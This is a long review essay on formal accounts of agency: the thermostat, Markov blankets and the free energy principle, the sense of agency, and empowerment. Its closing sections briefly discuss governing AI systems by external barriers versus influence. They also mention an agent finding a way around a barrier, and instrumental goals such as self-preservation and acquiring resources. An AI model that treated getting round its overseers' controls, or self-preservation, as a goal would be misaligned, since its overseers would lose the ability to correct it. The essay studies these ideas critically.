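Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain an intentional stance, and according to Orseau and colleagues it is on a "knife edge". The rule "start heating if it's too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Suppose the rule takes 12 bits to describe and the goal takes 11. The odds are then 2 to 1 that the thermostat is an agent, but in a language where the goal took 13 bits and the rule still took 12, they would be 2 to 1 against. Watching the thermostat for longer wouldn't change the odds, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

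Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing the thermostat's heater with a device that cools the room. The thermostat would still switch the device on whenever the room was cold, making it even colder, so the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

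The causal test's verdict seems to be the most informative of the four, because it is a claim about the thermostat that could be false. Consistent interpretations and teleo-environments establish only that we may describe the thermostat in terms of beliefs and goals, which is true of almost anything. The comparison with devices is useful when one description is much shorter than the other, as with AlphaGo. But the causal test attributes no particular beliefs to the thermostat, so it can't replace an interpretation map if we want to know what a system believes.

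### Is agency relative?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that a system is or isn't an agent only relative to certain choices we make, which they call a reference frame. They start from four conditions, taken largely from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran and others. An agent must have a boundary with its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to its inputs. They argue that each condition depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't settle.

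We can draw a system's boundary in more than one place. In Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, we could treat the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we include, as Kenton and colleagues say of their own method. Attributing a goal requires a rule for excluding trivial ones, since otherwise we could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Similarly, if nothing is ever rewarded, every behaviour is optimal. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat adapts in the sense that its output varies with the temperature, but not in the sense of changing the rule it follows.

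Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. At most, they show that many systems have two frames that give different answers. It doesn't follow that both frames are equally good. A passenger's speed also depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or to the track, but physics has exact rules for converting one speed into the other. Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency, and they say it is unclear how to choose a frame. They suggest that Dennett's criterion of usefulness could become a principle for choosing one.

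Some of this relativity is harmless. Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat is not an agent by itself but is one together with its designers. These claims are about two different systems, so both can be true. Once we have fixed the boundary and the variables, it is a matter of fact whether the system would behave differently if the heater cooled the room. Relativity about goals is more troubling, because people who agree about everything a system would do may still disagree about its goals.

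We have to choose the system's boundary first, because it determines what counts as an input or an action. Abel and colleagues mention one mathematical way to draw it, the Markov blanket. This is a set of variables such that, once we know their values, the inside of the system is statistically independent of the outside.

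## Where does an agent end and its environment begin?

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s for networks of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. Karl Friston uses them in his free energy principle to separate an agent from its surroundings. He claims that, under certain conditions, the inside of anything with such a boundary can be read as holding beliefs about the outside.

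### A blanket around a heater

Suppose a timer controls a heater, and both the heater and the sun warm a room. The season affects how often the sun shines, and a thermometer shows the room's temperature. In a network like this, a variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The heater's blanket is therefore the timer, the room's temperature and the sun. Once we know these three, learning the season or the thermometer's reading gives us no more information about whether the heater is on.

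The sun belongs in the blanket even though it doesn't affect the heater. Ignoring the timer, suppose that the heater is on half the time, that the sun independently shines half the time, and that either is enough to make the room warm. If the room is warm, the probability that the heater is on is 2/3. If we then learn that the sun is shining, the probability falls to 1/2, and if we learn that it isn't, the probability rises to 1.

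The arrows in this network never form a loop, but an animal affects its surroundings and they affect it in turn. The free energy principle therefore divides the states of such a system into four kinds. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, mention the example of an eye looking at an object:

| State | Example | Direct influences on it |
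|---|---|---|
| External | Location of the object | External, sensory, active |
| Sensory | Activity in the retina | External, sensory, active |
| Active | State of the eye muscles | Sensory, active, internal |
| Internal | Activity in the visual cortex | Sensory, active, internal |

The blanket is supposed to consist of the sensory and active states. It need not be a physical surface, though in a cell it might include the membrane.

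### How a boundary becomes a belief

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) claim that we can construe anything with a Markov blanket as performing elementary Bayesian inference, provided it reaches a nonequilibrium steady state. In such a state, energy flows through the system while the long-run probabilities of its conditions stay the same, roughly as in an animal that eats and keeps warm.

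The argument has two steps. The first describes how such a system moves:

f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇ℑ(x)

f is the average direction of change from state x, and ℑ is the surprisal of x, −ln p(x), under the system's own long-run distribution. The gradient ∇ℑ points towards less probable states. Γ measures the random fluctuations that would scatter the system if nothing opposed them, and the term −Γ∇ℑ is the motion that brings it back towards probable states. The term with Q, which physicists call solenoidal flow, is a circulation among equally probable states, like walking round a hill without going up or down.

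The second step pairs the inside with the outside. Suppose that whenever a rock's surface is 2 degrees warmer than usual, its core is on average 1 degree warmer and the air around it 3 degrees warmer. We can read a core that is 1 degree warmer than usual as representing a belief that the air is probably about 3 degrees warmer. The scatter of air temperatures around that average gives the spread of the belief. As the surface temperature changes, so do the average core temperature and the belief.

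Aguilera and colleagues list what this argument needs:

1. The only direct influences are those in the table.
2. The system settles into a steady state, and its motion fits the formula.
3. Given the present state of the blanket, internal and external states are statistically independent.
4. The circulation doesn't link the four kinds of state to one another.
5. Each most likely internal state corresponds to one most likely external state, and the reverse.
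6. The average motion for a given blanket state describes how these most likely states change.

### Inert things and strange ones

If a rock can have beliefs in this sense, beliefs aren't enough to make something an agent. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), by Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, therefore sorts "particles", meaning anything with a blanket, into kinds. An active particle has active states, through which its inside can affect the outside, while an inert particle has none. A conservative particle is one that random fluctuations don't disturb, which is roughly true of a planet.

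In a strange particle, the active states do not directly influence the internal states. The internal states can register the particle's actions only through its senses, so the particle looks as if it infers its own actions as well as the state of the world. A brain is arguably in this position when it learns from receptors in the muscles that an arm has moved. Friston and his co-authors think that strange particles may be the best description of sentient behaviour, but they say only that such particles look as if they make inferences.

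*Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles* (2024), a commentary on their paper, extends the idea to a particle's beliefs about its own internal states. Some of these states are hidden from others in the same particle, so the higher-level states have to infer the lower-level ones through the senses. The commentary also considers particles with several such levels.

Whether a rock is an inert particle depends on how we divide it up. Suppose we treat its outer layer as sensory, the layer beneath as active and the core as internal. The core warms the second layer, and the air can reach that layer only through the outer one, so the second layer fits the definition of an active state. The rock still isn't a strange particle, because the second layer also warms the core directly.

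A thermostat, however, seems to qualify as strange if its controller gets no direct signal from the heater. The heater warms the room, the room affects the thermometer, and only the thermometer affects the controller. Yet the thermostat still fails Kenton and colleagues' causal test. Strangeness therefore separates thermostats from rocks but does not show that a thermostat adapts its behaviour to the effects of its actions.

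### Errors in the derivation

The earlier argument for reading internal states as beliefs also has problems. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) shows that papers on the principle had used two definitions of a blanket as if they were equivalent. One is about direct influences (assumption 1) and the other is about statistical independence (assumption 3), and neither implies the other.

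One of the counterexamples has a single variable of each kind and exactly the influences that the table allows. The internal and external variables don't influence each other directly, but they still have a correlation of about 0.15 once the blanket is known.

This can happen because the present state of a blanket doesn't record its past. For example, at dusk after a sunny day, a rock's surface has already cooled, but its core and the soil around it are still warm. Someone who knew only the surface temperature could learn more about the soil by drilling into the core.

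Biehl and colleagues also find a counterexample to the central lemma of Friston's 2013 derivation. According to the lemma, we can attach a belief to each internal state so that the system's motion reduces variational free energy, the upper bound on surprisal. The counterexample is a system that meets both blanket conditions but has no such set of beliefs. Even where suitable beliefs exist, they can be arbitrarily far from the correct posterior. Friston argued that the KL divergence between the belief and the posterior must be zero because it doesn't change as the internal and active states change, but a constant divergence can be greater than zero.

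Later versions associate the belief with the most likely internal state for each blanket state, as I did with the rock's average core temperature.

That version avoids the counterexamples, but it makes the belief depend only on the blanket. Someone could work out the "belief" by measuring the rock's surface, without knowing anything about the core, so it is unclear in what sense the core holds the belief.

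Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied that some of these observations were correct but that none refuted the principle. They acknowledged that early papers hadn't stated the flow conditions explicitly, and said that the principle applies only to systems that meet both definitions of a blanket. They found the gap between belief and posterior unremarkable, since approximate inference usually leaves such a gap. They also noted that *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston's book-length treatment, contained at least one technical error.

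This reply protects the principle by narrowing it. Someone now has to check that a thing meets the conditions before attributing beliefs to it, because its persistence alone is no longer enough. The critique doesn't affect models such as the T-maze agent, where the modeller assumes an agent that minimises expected free energy.

### How many systems qualify?

Aguilera and colleagues checked the conditions in linear systems whose parts influence one another only weakly, which are among the simplest systems that could meet them. They found that few such systems have an exact Markov blanket. Assumption 4, that there is no circulation between the four kinds of state, is even harder to meet because each kind must influence its neighbours exactly as much as they influence it.

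Together with the influences in the table, this leaves a chain of external, sensory, active and internal states, in which each kind connects only to its neighbours. Friston, Da Costa and Parr give the example of a bacterium whose membrane lies over the filaments that move it, and suggest that such chains may be common where influences have a short range. For the eye, however, such a chain would mean that the retina could affect the visual cortex only through the eye muscles.

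A rock in a dark cellar comes closer to meeting the conditions than most animals do, because heat passes between its neighbouring layers by the same rule in both directions. An animal, by contrast, can see the sun without affecting it. Aguilera and colleagues argue that living things need such asymmetric interactions, for example to regulate what they take in from their surroundings.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr allow some circulation, such as between the air and a vibrating eardrum. This circulation restores the direct links that the chain removes. Aguilera and colleagues say it isn't clear how this version leads to free energy minimisation. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Dalton Sakthivadivel replies that having no circulation between inside and outside was never a strict test of whether something counts as a system.

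The last assumption causes a different problem. Suppose a rock's core warms by one degree an hour in the morning and cools by one degree an hour in the evening, and its surface passes through 20 degrees once in each period. The core's average rate of change when the surface is at 20 degrees is zero, which is wrong on both occasions. In simulations by Aguilera and colleagues, a variable that followed such averages drifted away from the real system even when the random fluctuations were tiny. Some defenders say the principle holds only on average, but Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population maximises its fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what any one organism will do.

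In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about these averages, but argue that the critics misinterpreted surprisal and free energy. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* describes whole paths through time instead of momentary states. This helps with the rock at dusk, since the surface's full history would show that the day had been sunny. But an observer would then have to know that history, and the rock's core at dusk doesn't contain all of it.

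### The map and the boundary

Even an exact blanket might be a feature of the model rather than of the world. Suppose we add a duct to the network in the first example, so that the heater warms the duct and the duct warms the room. The heater's blanket is now the timer and the duct, and no longer includes the room or the sun. The heater is the same, but its blanket has changed because the network includes more detail.

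Jelle Bruineberg and three co-authors make this kind of objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021). They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are tools for working out what a modeller can ignore, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between agents and their environments. The mathematics justifies Pearl blankets, but justifying Friston blankets requires further philosophical premises about how the model relates to the world.

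*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) accepts the distinction but sees a continuum between the two uses. This seems right for a cell. Biologists have independent evidence that the membrane controls what gets in and out, so a blanket that followed the membrane would be more than a convenience. But the blanket itself doesn't provide that evidence. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022), another commentary, goes further than Bruineberg and argues that Friston blankets don't achieve what their proponents want even if we accept them.

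One could also require an agent to maintain its own boundary, as a person's body does when a cut heals. This excludes rocks, which stay chipped, but a candle flame also keeps its shape by drawing in fuel and air, and few people would call it an agent.

### Groups and parts

Markov blankets can also nest. A cell has one, and the animal it belongs to may have one too, which raises the question of whether both could be agents. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* leaves particles made of other particles for later work.

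Kulveit, in his interview with Filan, calls this the problem of hierarchical agency. We often treat a company and its employees as wanting different things. Game theory describes how agents on the same level interact, but Kulveit thinks we lack a comparable theory of how a larger agent relates to the agents that make it up. Richard Ngo's *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* (2025) looks for principles that would apply at every level, and treats an agent as a coalition of smaller ones.

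A group can look like an agent whose parameters differ from those of every member. Suppose three people vote on two options, and each prefers the first by 1 nat and chooses with a precision of 1. Each votes for the first option with probability 0.73, so if they vote independently, the majority chooses it with probability 0.82. An observer who saw only the group's decisions, and assumed that the group also preferred the first option by 1 nat, would estimate its precision at about 1.5.

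In *As One and Many* (2025), Waade, Olesen and colleagues simulated a group of active inference agents behind a shared blanket, gave the group a slot machine problem, and estimated its generative model from its behaviour. Even in this simple case, the group's model wasn't just a copy of its members' models. Their method shows how one could measure a group's apparent beliefs, but it doesn't settle whether a real company has a blanket. Employees go home, talk to customers and work for other organisations, so much of what affects the inside of a company doesn't pass through any obvious boundary.

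### Interference across a boundary

The table of direct influences is a useful start for defining interference with an agent. If a man grabs the woman's finger and presses the light switch with it, he acts directly on an active state. If he drugs her, he acts directly on her internal states. We can say that he bypasses her senses in both cases without deciding whether her internal states encode beliefs.

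The statistical definition is less useful because it concerns long-run probabilities. If a nurse injects a patient every day, the injections become part of the patient's normal pattern. The modeller must then either redraw the Markov blanket to include the needle or conclude that the patient has no blanket.

Whether an act crosses a boundary also depends on whether we draw the boundary around an individual or a group. A company that secretly drugged its employees to make them work harder would cross each employee's boundary but not its own. Crossing a boundary isn't always objectionable, since a patient may have asked for an injection. To tell treatment from assault, we need to know what the patient wants, which the Markov blanket doesn't specify.

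Deception doesn't need to cross the boundary. The accomplice's foil and the friend's honest tip both reached the woman through her senses, and both times she moved her own finger.

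## How do felt control and real control differ?

The woman would probably feel that she had turned on the light herself, whether the foil or the friend's tip had led her to the switch. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency, a term they also use for a person's judgement that she caused an outcome. Real control depends on how much the outcome would change if she acted differently. People can have one without the other. If her footsteps trigger a hidden sensor that opens a door behind her, she controls the door without feeling that she does. If she presses a lift button just as a timer closes the doors, she may feel that she closed them, even though they would have closed anyway.

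### How people infer that they did something

Most explanations of the sense of agency start from the comparator model, in which the brain's forward model uses a copy of the motor command to predict sensory signals. The brain then compares this prediction with the signals it receives. If they match, the person experiences the event as her own doing, and otherwise as something that happened to her. Faulty predictions could help explain delusions of control, in which people with schizophrenia feel that someone else is moving their bodies, because even their own movements would fail to match what the brain predicted.

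In Daniel Wegner's theory of apparent mental causation, people use clues from outside the motor system to judge whether they caused a movement. They infer that they did if they thought of it just beforehand, if the movement fits the thought, and if nothing else seems to have caused it. Experimenters have made people feel responsible for movements they didn't make by first prompting them to think of those movements. The comparator model can't easily explain this, because there was no motor command to copy.

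Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, propose that the brain uses both kinds of clue and combines them by Bayes' rule. If A stands for "I did that", m for the signals from the motor system and c for a clue from outside it, then

p(A | m, c) ∝ p(m | A) p(c | A) p(A)

The sense of agency is the posterior on the left. Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that the cues are independent once we know who acted. Moore and Fletcher acknowledge that this assumption may not always hold.

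Suppose the woman in the lift starts with a probability of 0.5 that she is the one closing the doors. If she is, they start to close when she expects with probability 0.9. If something else is closing them, they do so with probability 0.2. The doors close when she expects, so her posterior is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82

Now suppose the button isn't connected to anything, and a timer closes the doors at the moment she expects, whether or not she presses it. She sees the same match and reaches the same probability, 0.82, although she has no control over the doors. If the same thing happens on her next ride, it rises to 0.95.

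She has applied Bayes' rule correctly to a model that underestimates how often the doors would close on time without her. If she thought that half of the lifts she doesn't control had such a timer, the probability of a match without her would be 0.6, and a single match would raise her probability only from 0.5 to 0.6. She could also discover the timer by not pressing the button, but if she always presses it, every ride will seem to confirm that it works. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew worry in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) that people could similarly go on feeling in control while a machine's advice increasingly determined what they did.

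The Bayesian account also explains why an outside clue matters more when the motor signals are weak. Suppose the woman happened to think about the doors just before they closed, and that this thought has a probability of 0.8 if she closed them and 0.3 if she didn't. With no other evidence, the thought raises the probability that she closed them from 0.5 to 0.73. If she has already seen the match, the probability rises only from 0.82 to 0.92. Moore and Fletcher review an experiment with this pattern, in which prompting people with the outcome of a movement influenced their sense of agency more when they hadn't moved voluntarily.

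Moore and Fletcher also cite a study by Michel Desmurget and others of seven patients undergoing brain surgery. When the surgeons stimulated the parietal cortex, the patients felt an intention to move. With stronger stimulation, they reported that they had moved, although they hadn't. Strong stimulation of the premotor cortex made the patients move without noticing. Moore and Fletcher conclude that an internal cue, the intention, can create the sense of agency by itself. But the patients couldn't see their own bodies, and Moore and Fletcher expect that seeing an arm lie still would have weakened the illusion.

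Outside evidence can also override the internal cue. In experiments on "choice blindness", people accept and justify a choice they never made after an experimenter presents it as theirs. Anarchic hand syndrome is the reverse case. A patient's hand makes movements that appear to have a goal, and may even obey spoken instructions, but the patient doesn't feel that he willed them or can stop them.

Moore and Fletcher call the evidence for their theory convincing but indirect. A more direct test would vary the reliability of two cues separately and check whether people changed the weight they gave to each, as they do when judging an object's size by sight and touch.

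More recent experiments challenge the comparator model's claim that people compare the outcome with a prediction. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, asked people to aim at areas on a screen and then altered the visual feedback. People's sense of agency depended on whether the feedback matched their goal, even when their movement was the wrong one for achieving it. If this result holds more widely, a device that secretly corrected a person's bad aim could leave her sense of agency intact. Moore and Fletcher's theory could account for the result by treating a match with the goal as the relevant cue, but it would then need to explain why the motor prediction added nothing.

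### Intentional binding

People asked whether they caused something may reason about the answer instead of reporting a feeling. Many researchers therefore use an indirect measure called intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are.

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, asked nine people to watch a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds. They pressed a key whenever they liked and reported where the hand had been when they pressed it. They also judged the time of a tone that sounded by itself. In other trials, the key press produced a tone 250 milliseconds later, and they judged the time of either the press or the tone. They placed the press 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier than when each occurred alone, so the interval between them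 seemed 61 milliseconds shorter.

The researchers then made the participants' hands twitch with a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex, and played the tone 250 milliseconds later. This time the interval seemed 58 milliseconds longer. A pulse over another area, which made a click but no movement, had little effect. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain has a specific mechanism for binding intentional actions to their effects. They speculated that the twitches might have reversed the effect because the brain separates events that the person couldn't have linked by her own agency.

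In a second experiment, 12 other people pressed a key and heard a tone after 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds. When the interval stayed the same throughout a block of trials, their judgments of when the tone occurred were 97, 35 and 11 milliseconds earlier, respectively, than for a tone alone. When the intervals were mixed, the shift at 250 milliseconds fell to 32 milliseconds, and at the longer intervals the tone seemed slightly late. Binding depends heavily on how soon and how predictably the effect follows. At 250 milliseconds, the tone's shift in the fixed blocks was about twice as large as in the first experiment, so a single figure for binding means little without a comparison from the same study.

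Legaspi and Toyoizumi (2019), in *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency*, explain both the binding and the reversal without a special mechanism for intentions. In their model, a person has only a noisy sense of when each event happened. If she infers that her press caused the tone, she expects the tone to follow by about 230 milliseconds, and she adjusts her estimates of both times to fit. The press moves by

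σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_O² + σ_AO²) × (sensed interval − 230)

Here σ_A and σ_O are the spreads of her errors about the action and the outcome, and σ_AO is the spread of the delay she expects. The tone's estimated time moves in the opposite direction by a similar amount, with σ_O² in the numerator. The less reliable a signal is, the more its estimated time moves.

When Haggard and colleagues' participants judged single events, they thought a key press happened 6 milliseconds later than it did, and a tone 15 milliseconds later. A 250-millisecond interval between the press and the tone should therefore feel like 259 milliseconds. This is longer than the expected 230, so the adjustment draws the two events together. But the participants thought a twitch happened 83 milliseconds later than it did, so the same interval between a twitch and a tone should feel like 182 milliseconds. This is shorter than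 230, so the adjustment pushes the twitch and the tone apart.

The table compares the observed shifts with those the model's formula predicts for an average trial, assuming the participant always infers causation. All values are in milliseconds, and positive values are shifts to a later time.

| Event before the tone | Observed shift in that event | Observed shift in the tone | Model's shift in that event | Model's shift in the tone |
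|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | +15 | −46 | +13 | −16 |
| Involuntary twitch | −27 | +31 | −27 | +20 |
| Click without movement | −7 | −8 | +2 | −1 |

The model correctly predicts the directions of the shifts for the press and the twitch, but accounts for less than half of the shortening after a voluntary press. If participants inferred causation on only some trials, the model's average shift would be even smaller. Legaspi and Toyoizumi also chose the 230 milliseconds and the prior probability of causation in each condition to fit existing results, and they claim only a qualitative match. Their prediction that binding varies from trial to trial would provide a stronger test. If a person infers causation on only some trials, her judged intervals should form two clusters, and the adjusted intervals should come from the trials on which she reports that her action caused the tone.

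### Does binding measure agency or causality?

Legaspi and Toyoizumi equate the sense of agency with a person's confidence in her best causal explanation of what she sensed. Her confidence is high if the timing fits, she already thought causation was likely, and her senses are precise. She doesn't need to have intended the action, so even an involuntary twitch could produce a strong sense of agency if she sensed it precisely enough.

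In Legaspi and Toyoizumi's model, stronger binding can go with a weaker sense of agency. Wolpe, Haggard and colleagues (2013), in *Cue integration and the perception of action in intentional binding*, varied how reliably people could hear the tone. According to Legaspi and Toyoizumi, the perceived time of a less reliable tone shifted further towards the action. Their model reproduces this because an unreliable time estimate is easier to adjust, but it also implies that the person is less confident that she caused the tone.

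Binding may not require an intention. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, an experiment by a team led by Keisuke Suzuki and Warrick Roseboom, used virtual reality to compare trials with and without an intentional action while matching the timing and location of what participants perceived. Binding was equally strong in both. A blog post by a team member, NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), describes the alternative as "causal binding", in which the brain draws together any events it infers to have a common cause.

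Other studies support the same conclusion. *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* compared voluntary movements, passive movements and external events that were about equally predictable, and found no evidence that intention contributes to binding. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that the earlier evidence for a role of intention came from flawed experiments, and that any effect of intention is small. It also argues that causal inference explains the reversal with magnetic pulses better than intention does.

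*My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026) failed to replicate intentional binding in virtual reality. At delays of 400 and 600 milliseconds, participants compressed the interval between movement and outcome more after passive movements than after active ones, and at 200 milliseconds there was no difference. The researchers inferred that their participants had no implicit sense of agency. That inference assumes that binding measures the sense of agency, which *The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026) calls a misinterpretation. Causal binding alone also gives no obvious reason for passive movements to produce more compression.

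Some evidence still connects binding with agency. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) found similar binding whether people acted alone, with another person or with a computer, which suggests that binding mainly reflects how predictable the effect is. In human pairs, however, people who reported more agency also showed stronger binding and tended to lead the movement. Binding may therefore reflect influence over a shared action, or leaders may find the outcome easier to predict because they decide when the movement starts.

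The dispute is about which feeling or belief binding reflects, but binding would not measure real control under either answer. In Legaspi and Toyoizumi's model, a person's sense of time shifts in the same way whether she caused an event or mistakenly inferred that she did from a well-timed coincidence. Measuring real control requires comparing what would happen after different actions.

### Empowerment

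Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of this kind in 2005 and called it empowerment. It treats the world as a communication channel that carries information from an agent's actions to its later observations. The agent's empowerment is the capacity of this channel in bits:

E = max Σ p(a) p(o | a) log₂ [p(o | a) / p(o)]

The sum is over actions a and observations o and gives the mutual information between them. The maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities p(a) to the actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it usually does.

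If the lift doors always close when the woman presses the button and always stay open when she doesn't, her empowerment over the doors is 1 bit, because she can choose between two distinct outcomes. If they close with probability 0.9 when she presses and 0.2 when she doesn't, her empowerment is about 0.40 bits. With the timer, the doors close whatever she does, so p(o | a) is the same for both actions and her empowerment is zero. In any of these lifts, a match between what she predicted and what happened could lead her to assign a probability of 0.82 to having closed the doors herself.

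Wilson and colleagues, including Polani, apply empowerment to the agent in the T-maze with the cheese, the shock and the cue. At the start, each arm is equally likely to give cheese or a shock, so choosing between the arms gives the agent no control over what it sees. It can effectively choose only between an arm and the cue, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

Once the agent has entered an arm, it sees the same thing whatever it does next, so its empowerment is zero. If it visits the cue instead and learns that the cheese is on the right, it can go right for cheese, go left for a shock, or stay and see the signal again. These three distinct outcomes give it an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues conclude that exploring increases empowerment, and that an agent minimising free energy can therefore gain control without explicitly aiming for empowerment.

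### What the agent knows and what it could do

The cue didn't move the cheese or open a new path. An observer who already knows that the cheese is on the right can predict three distinct outcomes from the start, so by her model the agent has 1.585 bits of control before it visits the cue. Similarly, a thief could open a locked safe by dialling the right numbers, but this control is of little use to him until he learns them.

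Wilson and colleagues therefore distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true probabilities of each action's outcomes, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's own beliefs about those probabilities. In the maze, they set the agent's beliefs to the true probabilities, averaged over both possible locations of the cheese, so the two measures are equal. The measures differ in the lift with the timer. If the woman is certain that the button works perfectly, her subjective empowerment over the doors is 1 bit, but her objective empowerment is zero.

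Subjective empowerment resembles the sense of agency, but it concerns what she could do next, whereas the sense of agency concerns what she has just done. The two can differ. If she presses a button that destroys the control panel, she may be sure both that she caused the damage and that she can no longer control the lift.

The distinction also limits the claim that exploring increases empowerment. If the woman tries not pressing the button and sees the doors close anyway, she learns that she has less control than she thought. This is useful to know, but it lowers her subjective empowerment from 1 bit to zero.

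Learning about the maze does not always increase control either, because the agent must still be able to act on what it learns. If the modeller counts the location of the cheese as a hidden state, entering an arm is as informative as visiting the cue, but it leaves the agent with no empowerment.

### What the agent would actually do

The formula takes the maximum over all the probabilities with which the agent could choose its actions, regardless of what it wants. Wilson and colleagues call this maximum potential empowerment. Actual empowerment takes the agent's preferences into account, so it is usually smaller. In an example they borrow from Polani, a footballer with the ball could send it almost anywhere, but if he is in front of an open goal, his wish to score leaves him only one option.

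An agent that loves cheese always has zero actual empowerment. It will visit the cue and then go to the cheese, and if we can predict its every action, its actions carry no information. This is a serious problem for actual empowerment as a measure of control, because the agent gets exactly what it wants.

An agent that chose less reliably would have more actual empowerment. If it sampled its second action from the softmax probabilities in the earlier worked example, it would miss the cheese about 13% of the time and its actions would carry about 0.64 bits of information. The increase would come only from sometimes doing things it didn't want to do.

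One way to avoid this is to vary what the agent wants. After visiting the cue, an agent that wanted a shock could get one, and an agent that wanted to see the signal again could stay. If the three desires are equally likely, they carry 1.585 bits of information about outcomes, even though each agent's behaviour is perfectly predictable once we know its desire. An agent that would end up with cheese whatever it wanted would score zero. This measure fits the ordinary idea of control better, but to use it we have to know what the agent wants and say which other desires it might have had.

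Wilson and colleagues would ideally measure "true empowerment", meaning what the agent can really do given its possible mistakes and its preferences. They have no workable definition of it, so they use subjective potential empowerment instead.

### Which outcomes count?

Empowerment also depends on which observations the modeller includes. In a widely used software version of the T-maze, each observation combines one of four positions, one of three rewards and one of two contexts, making 24 possible observations. Because the agent always sees where it has gone, each action leads to different observations, so empowerment is already at its maximum on the first step and the cue can't increase it. Wilson and colleagues designed their simpler maze partly for this reason, and they warn that anyone repeating the analysis in the standard version should count only the relevant kinds of observation.

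The measure counts trivial and important differences equally. A prisoner who can tune a radio to any of eight stations has 3 bits of empowerment over what he hears, while a free woman deciding whether to leave the country has only 1 bit over where she lives. His score is higher even though her decision matters far more and he would gladly exchange his radio for it.

Wilson and colleagues propose counting only observations that the agent has preferences about. This would exclude the radio if the prisoner didn't care what he heard, but if he slightly preferred some stations to others, it would give him 3 bits again. The formula counts how many outcomes an agent can tell apart and bring about reliably, regardless of how much the agent values them.

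Empowerment also leaves out effects that the agent never observes. A woman whose footsteps open a door behind her has no empowerment over the door if she never turns round, even though someone else may be walking through it. When judging responsibility, we would want to count effects on other people whether or not the agent notices them.

### From a maze to governance

Wilson and colleagues treat their three values of empowerment as "phenotypes" of low, intermediate and high agency. They argue that as an AI system's empowerment rises, its governance must shift from external control to internal influence. They say that an agent with zero empowerment responds only to external constraints, such as physical barriers. An agent with an intermediate value also responds to attempts to shape its preferences, and one with the maximum value requires social or normative input that engages its model of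 the world.

The experiment gives little support for this. In medicine and psychiatry, a phenotype is a fairly stable characteristic on which individuals differ. In the experiment, all three values come from the same agent at different positions in the same maze. By this classification, an agent that walked from the cue into an arm would go from high agency to none in one step, though its preferences and way of making decisions would not have changed.

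The classification also depends on how far ahead we look. At the start, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment over its next observation. But if it has two moves and can respond to the signal, it can choose whether its second observation is cheese, a shock or a signal. Its empowerment over that observation is 1.585 bits, so the same starting position counts as "high" instead of "intermediate".

Wilson and colleagues also did not test any methods of governance. External constraints can affect an agent with high empowerment. If someone locks the left arm after the agent has visited the cue, trying to go left leaves the agent where it is, so only two distinct outcomes remain and its empowerment falls to 1 bit. A capable agent might find a way around a barrier, and influencing its preferences might then work better. But that would depend on the agent's planning skill and the quality of the barrier,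 and the experiment varied neither.

### Combining empowerment with curiosity

Others have put empowerment into the definition of agency itself. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, proposes that an agent maintains itself through a balance between curiosity and empowerment. He writes this as a function for the agent to minimise:

A = α L_curiosity + β L_empowerment + γ L_mesa

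The curiosity term measures how badly the agent's predictions fit what happens. The empowerment term is the channel capacity from a series of actions to the agent's later sensor state. The last term stands for mesa-optimisers, parts of a trained system that pursue goals of their own. The coefficients α, β and γ weight the terms.

The signs in Kapelko's function don't fit the explanation given for it. With positive coefficients, minimising the function favours small prediction errors and low empowerment, but Kapelko says that a curious agent seeks out situations it predicts badly, in order to improve its model, and that an agent wants as much empowerment as possible. Leaving mesa-optimisers aside, the agent would do best in a dark room where it could predict everything and change nothing. Putting a minus sign before the empowerment term would give the agent a reason to leave, but it would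 still avoid prediction errors rather than seek them out.

Kapelko supports the definition by checking it against six instrumental goals, meaning goals that would help an agent achieve many different ends. For example, he attributes acquiring resources to empowerment, and self-preservation to both curiosity and empowerment. He acknowledges that there is no precise list of such goals, and says that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds" and may not be the only one. The check is also easy to pass, because almost anything useful for many purposes will give an agent more options or more information.

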